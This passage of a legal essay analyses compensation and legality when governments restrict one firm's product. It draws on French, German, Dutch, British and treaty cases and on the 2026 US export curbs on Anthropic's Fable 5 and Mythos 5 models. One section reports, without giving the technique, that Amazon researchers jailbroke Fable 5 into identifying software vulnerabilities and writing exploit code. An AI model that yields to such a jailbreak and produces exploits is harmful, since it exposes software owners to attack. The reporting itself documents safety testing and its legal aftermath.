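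The result in *Bennis* is hard to defend as fair, since Bennis neither caused the offence nor profited from it. A firm that sells a product to people who misuse it does profit, so it has a weaker complaint. But suppose police could catch the misusers for $1 billion a year, and the government instead closes a careful supplier because that costs the budget nothing. The closure then saves the public money at the firm's expense, which is close to what the Takings Clause forbids.

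### A small chance of catastrophe

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a product worth $12 billion will cause $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the government should ban the product if there is no cheaper way to reduce the risk. Yet there is a 99% chance the product would have hurt nobody.

No established exception fits this case well. Necessity requires an imminent danger. The nuisance exception works best for harms that a court can observe or confidently predict, and judges are usually reluctant to stop a nuisance that is only possible. The contraband exception would cover the ban if a legislature outlawed the product, but its reasoning is circular, which is most troubling when the evidence of danger is thin. The national security argument depends on what this firm should have expected.

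The government would probably still win in court without needing an exception. A judge applying the Penn Central test can count a serious possible danger in the government's favour and leave the firm to disprove it, which is hard when the danger is a 1% chance of something that has never happened.

It is less clear whether refusing payment is fair. Exposing people to a serious risk can itself be wrong. Police who stop a drunk driver owe nothing for the interrupted journey, although most such journeys end safely. But the driver broke a known rule, and everyone roughly agrees on how dangerous drunk driving is. In the example, qualified experts might put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or at 0.1%, and the ban is worth its cost only if the chance is above 0.6%. If government owes nothing whenever it adopts the higher estimate, the firm bears the whole cost when that estimate is wrong.

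How officials treat similar firms helps show whether they believe their own estimate of the danger. If they stop every product with the same capabilities, they probably do, and the order resembles the egg rules. If they close one firm but let its competitors sell something equally dangerous, the public gets little protection, and it is much harder to believe that the order merely prevented the firm from doing harm.

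## How do other legal systems treat a loss that falls on one firm?

An American court may consider that a safety order hit one firm and spared its competitors, but the firm usually still has to prove a very large loss. Some European courts first ask whether the firm bore an unequal burden. In 1938 a French court ordered the state to pay compensation for a general law that stopped one company from selling its product. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion over a nuclear phase-out that its Constitutional Court had mostly upheld. Other European claims have failed, often because the firm had warning or years to adapt.

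### A French ban on imitation cream

The French company La Fleurette sold a cream substitute called Gradine, which was not made entirely from milk. A 1934 Act to protect dairy products banned the sale of all such substitutes, whether the maker called them cream or gave them "any fancy name". The Act did not name La Fleurette, but the company had to stop making Gradine. It asked the Minister of Agriculture for compensation, heard nothing for more than four months, and sued.

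France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled for the company in *Société anonyme des produits laitiers "La Fleurette"* (1938). The ban served the dairy industry, and nobody alleged that Gradine endangered health. Nothing in the Act or the parliamentary debates suggested that legislators meant the company to bear an abnormal burden. The court concluded that the burden "must be borne by society as a whole" and sent the case back to the minister to calculate the loss, with interest.

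This is very close to the *Armstrong* principle, but the French court treated that principle as sufficient and did not ask what share of the company's value had been lost or what its owners should have expected. The decision contrasts sharply with the American ruling on Powell's margarine, fifty years earlier, because the products were so similar.

French lawyers call the underlying idea *equality before public burdens*. *Responsabilité du fait des lois* (Long, Weil and colleagues) indexes the decision under liability without fault and "special harm", meaning harm that falls on one person or a few. *La responsabilité du fait des actes légaux* (Cossalter, Corbon and Kaltenecker, 2024), a set of course materials, lists the decision with an earlier case, *Couitéas* (1923). Couitéas had a court order to remove people from his land in Tunisia, but the government refused to enforce the order because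 it feared unrest. Although the refusal was lawful, the state owed him compensation.

Later decisions limited the principle. In 1966 the Conseil d'État accepted that the state could owe compensation for harm caused by a treaty, but rejected a radio company's claim because too many other people had suffered similar losses. The harm must also be serious and go beyond the ordinary risks of the business. Parliament can rule out compensation, and for decades French judges tended to infer that it had done so when a law protected health or public order. They no longer infer this merely because the law doesn't mention compensation.

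These limits would matter a great deal to the maker of a dangerous product. La Fleurette won partly because its product was harmless and the law helped its competitors. French legislators can also escape the principle by adding a sentence to a statute, whereas Congress cannot cancel the constitutional right to compensation under the Takings Clause that way.

In the 2019 *Paris Clichy* litigation, France's Conseil d'État accepted that the state can be liable for harm caused by an unconstitutional law, harm that usually goes uncompensated in the United States.

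### Special sacrifice and the German nuclear phase-out

German law has a similar idea, the *special sacrifice*. The Prussian legal code of 1794 provided compensation for people who had to give up their rights for the common good. After the Second World War, Germany's highest civil court used the idea to decide when a restriction amounted to expropriation, asking whether some owners had to make a sacrifice that others did not.

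Germany's Constitutional Court now defines expropriation much more narrowly, but unequal treatment still matters, as the country's nuclear phase-out shows. A 2002 law gave each reactor a fixed allowance of electricity that it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years. The law set no closing dates, and companies could move unused allowances to other reactors. In late 2010 a new government added enough allowances for about 12 more years per reactor on average. In March 2011 a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and by August Germany had cancelled the extra allowances and set a final date for every reactor.

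Subsidiaries of E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, three of Germany's four largest energy suppliers, challenged the 2011 law. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) that the law was not an expropriation. An expropriation requires the state to take property for itself or for someone else. A restriction on use does not qualify, even if it makes the property almost worthless, so an owner like Lucas, who could not build on his beachfront lots, could not show an expropriation.

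German owners have another argument, however, because a restriction must be proportionate and treat owners equally, which sometimes requires the state to offer payment or a transition period. The court examined the companies' losses separately and reached different results.

The companies received no compensation for losing the extra allowances of 2010, although these were by far the largest part of what they lost in quantity. The court saw them as a political grant that the companies had not earned and that had lasted only months. It also accepted that legislators could respond to greater public fear of a high-risk technology, even though Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors.

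The allowances from 2002 had much stronger protection. They were part of a transitional arrangement meant to let owners recover their investment and earn a reasonable profit after the original decision to end nuclear power. The new closing dates left Vattenfall unable to use about 46,000 gigawatt-hours, or 30% of its original allowance, and RWE unable to use between about 36,000 and 42,000 gigawatt-hours, or only 5% to 6%. E.ON and the fourth company, EnBW, could use all of their allowances and had spare capacity.

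An American court would very probably reject a claim based on a 6% loss. RWE succeeded in Germany because the state had made a definite promise and then broken it for some companies but not for their competitors. The German court looked closely at Vattenfall's Krümmel reactor, which had to close after about 27 years, while the others got roughly 32. Nobody had identified a current safety fault at Krümmel. Reactors of its type had reported more incidents on average, but the court did not accept that this justified treating Krümmel so much worse.

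It also mattered that fairer treatment would have placed little burden on the public. The unusable allowances equalled about eight and a half years of output from one reactor, compared with about 262 reactor-years in the whole 2002 allocation. The government could have avoided the problem by setting different closing dates.

The companies could also claim money they had spent because of the 2010 extension, but only if they spent it between 28 October 2010, when the lower house of parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced a moratorium. Spending based on an earlier coalition agreement or a draft bill did not count, because until parliament votes, "investors act at their own risk". American officials had used almost the same words to the owners of the Barnwell reprocessing plant, but the German companies had an enacted law to rely on for a few months.

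The German court did not protect expected revenue and profits as such, and it held that a licence is not normally property. The owners of the *Atlantic Star* lost in America for a similar reason, but the German court did treat the reactor and its permitted use as property. It also ruled out compensation for both an unusable allowance and the investment needed to use it.

German constitutional law has a separate rule against singling out. A law that restricts a basic right must apply generally, so legislators may not pick one case from several of the same kind and give it a special rule. They may regulate a single case if it is the only one of its kind and they have objective reasons. The 2011 law passed this test because it covered every remaining reactor. Under such a rule, a statute aimed at one firm would be open to challenge if the firm's competitors sold equally dangerous products.

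### From a court ruling to €2.4 billion

The 2016 judgment did not award the companies any money. A German owner has to challenge a disproportionate restriction rather than accept it and demand payment. The court left the closing dates in force and gave parliament until June 2018 to fix the defects. Parliament could extend the lives of some reactors, make it easier to sell allowances on reasonable terms, or pay compensation, which had to be adequate but could be less than the full value.

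Parliament chose to pay compensation under a 2018 law. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* put the cost at up to €1 billion. The law required companies to try to sell their allowances first. A company risked selling too cheaply if it accepted an offer, and losing its compensation if it refused one and later learned that the terms had been adequate.

In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court found this unreasonable (*The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020). The law had never taken effect because it required either approval from the European Commission or a binding statement that no approval was necessary, and the government had obtained only an informal letter.

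The government then negotiated a settlement. The payments appear in the government's bill to enact it, *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), which the lower house passed unchanged that June.

| Company | Wasted investment (€ million) | Unusable allowances (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 0 | 1,425.4 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 20.0 | 860.4 | 880.4 |
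| EnBW | 80.0 | 0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON (through PreussenElektra) | 42.5 | 0 | 42.5 |
| All four | 142.5 | 2,285.8 | 2,428.3 |

About 94% of the money was for unusable allowances. The contract with the companies, the *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), valued the allowances at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, a rate derived from market conditions. RWE's share covered 25.9 million megawatt-hours, or €860.4 million at that rate.

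Vattenfall's share was more complicated because it could still sell some allowances, so the public paid only for what Vattenfall could not recover from a buyer. PreussenElektra agreed to buy 13 million megawatt-hours from Vattenfall at €13.92 each, and the government added €19.30 per megawatt-hour to bring the price up to €33.22.

The amount of compensation was a compromise. According to the *Bericht zu TOP 14 für die 109. Sitzung des AfU* (2021), a report to parliament's environment committee, no court had ruled on the right amount, the interest or the method of calculation, and the government and the companies disagreed about the method. In return for the money, the companies gave up all their lawsuits over the phase-out. The government kept the right to recover the payments if European authorities found them to be unlawful state aid.

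The bill estimated the cost of negotiating the contract at €38,592 for the companies and €35,316 for the government. These are what Michelman calls settlement costs, and they are trivial compared with a payment of €2.4 billion, but the estimates exclude nearly ten years of litigation and a failed statute. A law that had set out the method of payment in 2011 might have avoided much of that.

### The European Convention on Human Rights

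The European Convention on Human Rights also protects property, and courts in the countries that have joined it ask whether a measure strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's interests. A measure fails if it makes the owner carry an "individual and excessive burden", a phrase from Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden (1982). In that case, Stockholm had permission to expropriate certain properties and stopped their owners from building on them, but for many years it neither bought the properties nor lifted the restrictions. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the owners could not get the time limits shortened or claim compensation.

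Singling out appears to be central to the test, but the burden must be excessive as well as individual. The convention also distinguishes depriving an owner of property, which normally calls for compensation, from controlling its use, where the lack of compensation is one factor to weigh.

Firms that depend on licences have found the test difficult to meet. In Fredin v. Sweden (1991), the authorities revoked a permit to dig gravel, and the court found no violation, partly because the law already allowed revocation when the owners invested. In a later case, an Irish mussel company lost a season's access to a harbour because of European environmental rules. The court thought the company should have seen the risk before the closure was announced, since the European Commission had already begun proceedings against Ireland.

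### Dutch coal plants and the value of notice

In December 2019 the Netherlands banned burning coal to generate electricity, with different start dates for different plants and no general compensation. RWE sued for €1.4 billion and Uniper for €1 billion, according to DutchNews.nl's *RWE and Uniper lose damages claim for coal plant closure* (2022). Both firms accepted that the government could ban coal but said it had to pay them. The Dutch state (2022) answered that the case was really about whether society must buy off polluters.

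The appeal court in The Hague ruled against Uniper in the Gerechtshof Den Haag's *Arrest van 24 juni 2025* (2025). Uniper had spent about €1.6 billion on a plant near Rotterdam that officially opened in 2016 and could burn coal only until 2030, when a ban would apply. It argued that the ban amounted to expropriation because the plant would be worthless without coal. The court replied that even if the plant had to close, Uniper would still have a lease of about 79 years on an attractive industrial site. The court assessed the whole enterprise, much as American courts assess the whole property. It also counted against Uniper that the company had written in its own sustainability report that it saw a future for its sites but not for coal.

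The same court rejected RWE's claim over its Amer plant in a second *Arrest van 24 juni 2025* (2025). RWE had bought the plant in 2009 and gradually converted it to burn biomass, with €2.3 billion of state support. From 2025, the ban prevented RWE from switching the plant back to coal. RWE said it would have to close the plant when the biomass subsidy ended in 2027. The court considered the interference moderate at most, since the plant dated from 1993 and would reach the end of its technical life in 2033 anyway.

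The court's view that RWE should have foreseen a ban weighed heavily against the company. RWE pointed to a 2003 letter in which a minister wrote that investors in coal plants needed to know that the plants could still run 15 years later. The court relied on later warnings, including a 2007 statement that emissions from coal plants would eventually be incompatible with the country's climate goals. RWE argued that a ban was foreseeable only if it rested on a law already in force or if a permit was due to expire. The court disagreed and held that clear government statements could be enough.

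This standard is demanding because governments often encourage an industry while warning it, and a court looking back can usually find a warning. Michelman's concern about officials who issue warnings to save money also applies here, although the Dutch warnings were specific and concerned a harm that everyone recognised.

The Dutch law has one provision about singling out, which allows the minister to help an operator that proves the ban hits it disproportionately hard compared with other coal plant operators. RWE complained that this was meaningless because the few operators were all in the same position. The complaint has some merit, since the provision cannot help when a law harms every firm in a small industry equally. But it would be useful to a firm that had to close while its competitors continued.

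The Hemweg plant in Amsterdam had to stop burning coal almost immediately, and the government compensated its owner, Vattenfall. Longer notice reduces a firm's loss. If a product would earn $1 billion a year for 12 years, an immediate ban costs the firm $12 billion, ignoring interest, while a ban announced ten years ahead costs it $2 billion. Notice can therefore substitute for compensation, but only when the public can safely wait. A government that closes a plant because it might explode next month can't offer ten years, so it can soften the loss only by paying.

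### British payments without a constitutional duty

Britain has no equivalent of the Takings Clause that lets courts strike down an Act of Parliament, so compensation for a ban depends mainly on what Parliament decides. After the 1996 school shooting in Dunblane, Parliament banned most handguns but paid owners for the guns they handed in. In 2000 it banned fur farming in England and Wales, largely on moral grounds, and provided for payments to the farmers who had to close.

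The handgun payments are striking because few products are more obviously dangerous. Under the American contraband exception, the government could probably have refused to pay. Parliament seems to have distinguished the danger of the guns from the conduct of people who had bought them legally and used them safely.

The payments covered the property people gave up but not dealers' lost trade. When a handgun distributor, Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd, complained to the European Court of Human Rights, the court treated the lost business as future income, not property. The German court similarly refused to protect profit prospects. Excluding future income could leave a firm with few physical assets and a valuable product without compensation for most of its loss.

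### Claims under investment treaties

Foreign companies can sometimes also bring claims before an international tribunal, because many countries have signed treaties that let investors from one country do so against another. The treaties typically require compensation for direct or indirect expropriation and promise *fair and equitable treatment*. Tribunals have read this promise as protecting investors against arbitrary or discriminatory conduct, and often against a government defeating expectations that it created itself.

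Governments can invoke the *police powers* defence, under which good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare is not expropriation. This defence is harder to make for an order against one foreign firm if local competitors are left free to do the same thing. A government that defeats the expropriation claim may still lose the claim about fair treatment. If the investor wins, tribunals usually try to compensate for the full loss, which is more generous than the "adequate" settlement that the German court required.

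Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, so it could bring a treaty claim against Germany over the phase-out. E.ON and RWE, as German companies, could not. Wilhelm and Grittmann (2016) put Vattenfall's claim at about €4.6 billion. The 2021 settlement ended the case, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, so there was no award. The government paid Vattenfall about 31% of the sum the company had claimed, but it is unclear from the settlement how much of the payment was due to the treaty claim and how much to Vattenfall's two victories in the Constitutional Court.

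RWE, as a German company, also brought a treaty claim against the Netherlands over the coal phase-out. GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase out* (2022) reported that RWE was continuing this claim after losing at first instance in the Dutch court, while Uniper was due to drop its own treaty claim as a condition of a government bail-out.

Critics of these treaties object that officials who fear having to pay billions in compensation may weaken a safety rule or never propose it. Germany and the Netherlands both kept their bans, which is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. But both are rich countries with experienced lawyers, and rules that a government abandons in advance don't lead to cases. Deterrence may also sometimes be useful, if it stops a restriction whose costs would exceed its benefits. The harder problem is that a foreign owner may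 be able to claim compensation for a loss that a domestic competitor must accept.

### What triggers payment, and how much

The systems differ in how much the firm can recover as well as in when it can recover anything.

| System | What triggers payment | How the law measures it |
|---|---|---|
| United States (regulatory takings) | Usually a very large loss, weighed with expectations and the character of the action | Market value of what government took |
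| France | A serious burden on one or a few, unless Parliament excludes payment | The loss attributable to the law |
| Germany | A disproportionate or unequal burden, or defeated reliance on a law | An adequate sum, which may be less than full value |
| European Convention | An individual and excessive burden | No fixed formula for restrictions on use |
| Britain | A decision by Parliament | The terms of the particular scheme |
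| Investment treaties | Expropriation or unfair treatment of a foreign investor | Usually the investor's full loss |

Suppose a domestic firm has a product worth $12 billion. Parliament passes a law inviting companies to expand, and the firm spends $300 million in response. Four months later parliament bans its product but leaves a competitor's equally risky product on sale. Under the French approach, the firm could seek compensation for its whole loss, but it might get nothing if parliament had ruled out compensation. Under the German approach, it would have a good claim to much of the $300 million and a strong complaint about unequal treatment, but no general right to the $12 billion.

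The German measure is easier to calculate, because accounts show what a firm spent between two dates, whereas the value of its future profits is a matter of opinion. That makes it a plausible model for an AI statute. It also creates less moral hazard than paying the full $12 billion, although the firm still has some reason to spend too much while the invitation lasts. However, a firm whose product became valuable through a cheap but brilliant invention would recover very little of its loss.

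## When is an order against one AI firm unlawful rather than compensable?

A firm that claims compensation for a restriction assumes that the government had the power to impose it. A firm that officials have singled out may have a stronger case arguing that they lacked that power or used it to punish the firm. Both arguments arose in 2026, when the federal government acted against Anthropic twice within four months.

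### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse.

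At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the company needed a licence "until further notice" to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered transfers to foreign employees at its offices in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

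The letter required a licence to serve some customers but left Anthropic free to serve Americans. Because it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, Anthropic cut off everyone. In practice, the requirement was a mandated shutdown of two products, with no date for their return. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale.

The order came in writing, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described the evidence behind it only verbally.

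### Several reasons for one order

Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

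Officials gave other explanations. One, quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), said that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a security threat, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites another report that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access.

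These reasons could all be true, but they support different orders. Concern about Chinese access would justify limits on some foreign users, while concern about jailbreaks would apply just as much to American criminals, whom the letter did not cover.

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

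Anthropic gave no figure for its loss in either statement. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so there were hardly any sales on which to base an estimate, and customers could still use the older models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially to go public. Kahn suggested that investors might now doubt its ability to stay at the cutting edge. The loss from such doubts could be far greater than the loss from 18 days of missed sales, but it would be much harder to prove.

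Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with official testers and a significant amount of computing power. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing. But a firm with two products offline is in a poor position to refuse, and a valuation based on lost sales would leave out whatever the firm conceded to get the products back online.

### Restrictions by request

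Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns *frontier models*, those at or near the current limit of general capability. Tillipman (2026) explained in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models the order covers. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners.

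The relevant section expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Lutnick's letter did not strictly contradict this because he relied on older export laws, and the order gives companies no rights enforceable in court. But the section made the letter harder to foresee. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

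OpenAI had a milder experience than Anthropic. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". In early July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch.

The government used the same method in December. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had found weaknesses in encryption and told the government about them. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

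A company that agrees to a government request has little basis for a lawsuit. There is no order for a judge to set aside, and informal pressure from officials does not amount to a taking, as the owners of the Barnwell reprocessing plant learned. Yet refusing may be unrealistic. Tillipman pointed out that the leading developers all want federal contracts and had seen what happened to Anthropic when it argued with the Pentagon. Officials who want to avoid lawsuits and compensation therefore have good reason to ask first and issue an order only if the company refuses.

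### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

An agency can do only what Congress has authorised, and legal authority was probably the weakest part of the June order. Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

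The first difficulty is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user in Paris sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a "release" of technology under the Commerce Department's rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it now has none.

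The government's best reply concerns *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, selling answers is at least a little like selling the model. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considered the legal authority plausible, though the facts were unclear.

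The second difficulty is scope, because a rule about military intelligence in particular countries is an odd basis for cutting off an accountant in Britain. The Act also provides for an interagency process to identify the emerging technologies that need controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

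Even a good argument may fail in court, because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A firm can still argue that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025) the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where the agency has gone entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. A firm would therefore have to show that Congress specifically forbade the June order, which is harder than showing that Congress never clearly allowed it.

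A government can also use a doubtful power for a few weeks and lift the restriction before any judge decides whether the power exists, because courts generally won't rule on a restriction that has ended. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot after the State Department stopped refusing its licence applications. Anthropic complied and negotiated, while one of its customers, the software company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

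### Bills of attainder and the TikTok law

The Constitution forbids *bills of attainder*, laws that punish a named or easily identifiable person without a trial. In United States v. Lovett (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the pay of three named government employees whom a congressional committee considered subversive. Courts have occasionally applied the ban to protect companies too. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a New York law that barred one electricity company, Consolidated Edison, from passing on to customers the cost of a shutdown at its nuclear plant.

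The ban restricts legislatures, and courts have mostly refused to apply it to executive agencies. It would therefore be of little use against a letter from the Commerce Secretary, although an official acting alone seems more likely to punish an enemy than a majority of both houses of Congress is. It could matter a great deal if Congress passed a statute naming an AI developer.

A law that names its target is not a bill of attainder unless it also imposes punishment. Judges consider whether the burden resembles historical punishments, whether it serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether legislators showed an intent to punish. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law giving the government custody of President Nixon's papers and tapes, but no other president's. The Court called Nixon "a legitimate class of one" because his papers needed urgent protection. In 1992 an appeals court held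 that the same law had taken his property, and the government eventually paid his estate $18 million.

That is a rare example of a law that singled out one owner, survived every challenge to its validity and still required payment. But the government had physically taken the papers, and an order to stop selling a product does not physically take anything.

TikTok made most of these arguments against the 2024 law that required its Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The D.C. Circuit rejected them in the same December ruling that rejected TikTok's takings claim. It held that the law was not a bill of attainder because the law's purpose was to prevent harm from foreign control rather than to punish, and the owner could avoid the ban by selling. The equal protection claim failed because the government had good reasons to treat TikTok separately after years of investigation and negotiation.

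In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, considering only the First Amendment claim. The Court relied on the risk that China would obtain data about some 170 million American users. It accepted that TikTok's size and foreign control justified special treatment, but it warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would require "a distinct inquiry and separate considerations".

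The TikTok rulings are discouraging for a company that Congress names after a long investigation, but less so for an American developer that receives an order by letter on a Friday afternoon. TikTok had nine months to find a buyer, Congress had debated the law publicly, and the main danger came from a foreign government's control of the company. A change of owner would not have removed the U.S. government's concern about Anthropic.

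### A class of one

Grace Olech asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, although it had asked other owners for 15 feet. In *Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed her to bring an equal protection claim as a single owner, or "class of one." Such a claimant must show that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for doing so.

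Anthropic's tests seem to provide a comparison with GPT-5.5. If that model could find the same flaws, it is hard to see why officials restricted only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* raised this question at the time and noted that officials' silence was leading people to speculate about a grudge.

But the government could fairly reply that Fable 5 was built on a much more capable model than GPT-5.5, so a hole in its safeguards might expose more than the few flaws Amazon found. OpenAI's next model also faced a restriction two weeks later, though by request. That makes the June order look less like a vendetta, and the government needs only a rational basis for it.

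The Supreme Court also limited these claims in Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture (2008), where it held that public employees cannot bring them and reasoned that some decisions depend on individual judgement. An officer who stops one speeding driver out of many has not denied that driver equal protection. A court could say the same of an official who acts on the only jailbreak the government knows about. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) thought equal protection was unlikely to matter in litigation over model releases, although they were considering general approval rules rather than a letter to one company.

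### Notice, hearings and retaliation

Due process normally entitles an owner to notice and a chance to respond before government takes away a protected interest. Anthropic got neither a detailed explanation nor a hearing. But in an emergency officials may act first and hear the owner afterwards, and the two sides were meeting within days. The firm must also show that it has an interest the law protects, which the owners of the *Atlantic Star* had similar trouble doing. Mark and Scher advised legislators to define exactly what entitlement a developer has and when it begins, because without one there may be nothing for due process to protect.

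The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for what it says, even by using a power they otherwise have. Anthropic made this argument in its other dispute. It had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the department designated the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

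Anthropic sued in two courts because the procurement statute behind one of the designations requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March. In her ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The department had cited the company's "hostile manner through the press" in its records as a reason for the designation. In August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims, including due process. Law & Crime reported that one of the few claims that failed was that the government had acted beyond its powers.

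The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. One consideration was that the order risked only "financial harm to a single private company", a phrase quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). Being singled out thus counted against the firm, since a judge has less harm to weigh against national security when an order hurts fewer companies.

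On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the department could not be sure Claude would work when needed. It found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

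The two courts drew opposite conclusions about the motive for the same campaign. The D.C. Circuit's view is easier to accept for the department's own purchases, since any customer may stop buying a product that won't do what it wants. It does not explain why other agencies had to stop using Claude for unrelated work. Frazier (2026) also objected, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

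In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the designation stands unless it does. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would reconsider, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

This history makes it natural to suspect retaliation in June, but does not prove it. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". But the government received a real report from Amazon and lifted the controls after Anthropic fixed the problem. Even the Center for American Progress, which was highly critical, accepted that another administration might have done something similar. Officials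 with mixed motives can usually defeat a retaliation claim by proving that they would have acted the same way without the improper motive.

### The trap for a claimant

A firm that wins any of these arguments normally gets the order lifted but receives no money. The Administrative Procedure Act allows suits only for relief "other than money damages". The Court of Federal Claims cannot award money for First Amendment violations, and in Egbert v. Boule (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers personally for retaliation. The firm generally has to show a taking to be paid for the time it was closed.

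In a takings suit, the claimant normally accepts that the order was valid and argues only that the government must pay for it. Under the Federal Circuit's eviction ruling, a claimant can also seek compensation for an unlawful order if officials issued it within their normal duties, but not if Congress had clearly forbidden it.

| The court's view of the order | Can the firm get it lifted? | Can the firm seek compensation? |
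|---|---|---|
| Within the agency's powers | No | Yes, if it can prove a taking |
| Beyond those powers, but part of officials' normal duties | Usually, though probably not for export controls | Yes, if it can prove a taking |
| Clearly forbidden by Congress | Yes | Probably not |

Stronger evidence that Congress forbade an order weakens a firm's takings claim for compensation. This conflict is especially sharp for export controls, because the firm has to show a specific prohibition to have the order declared beyond the agency's powers, and nearly the same evidence would defeat its takings claim.

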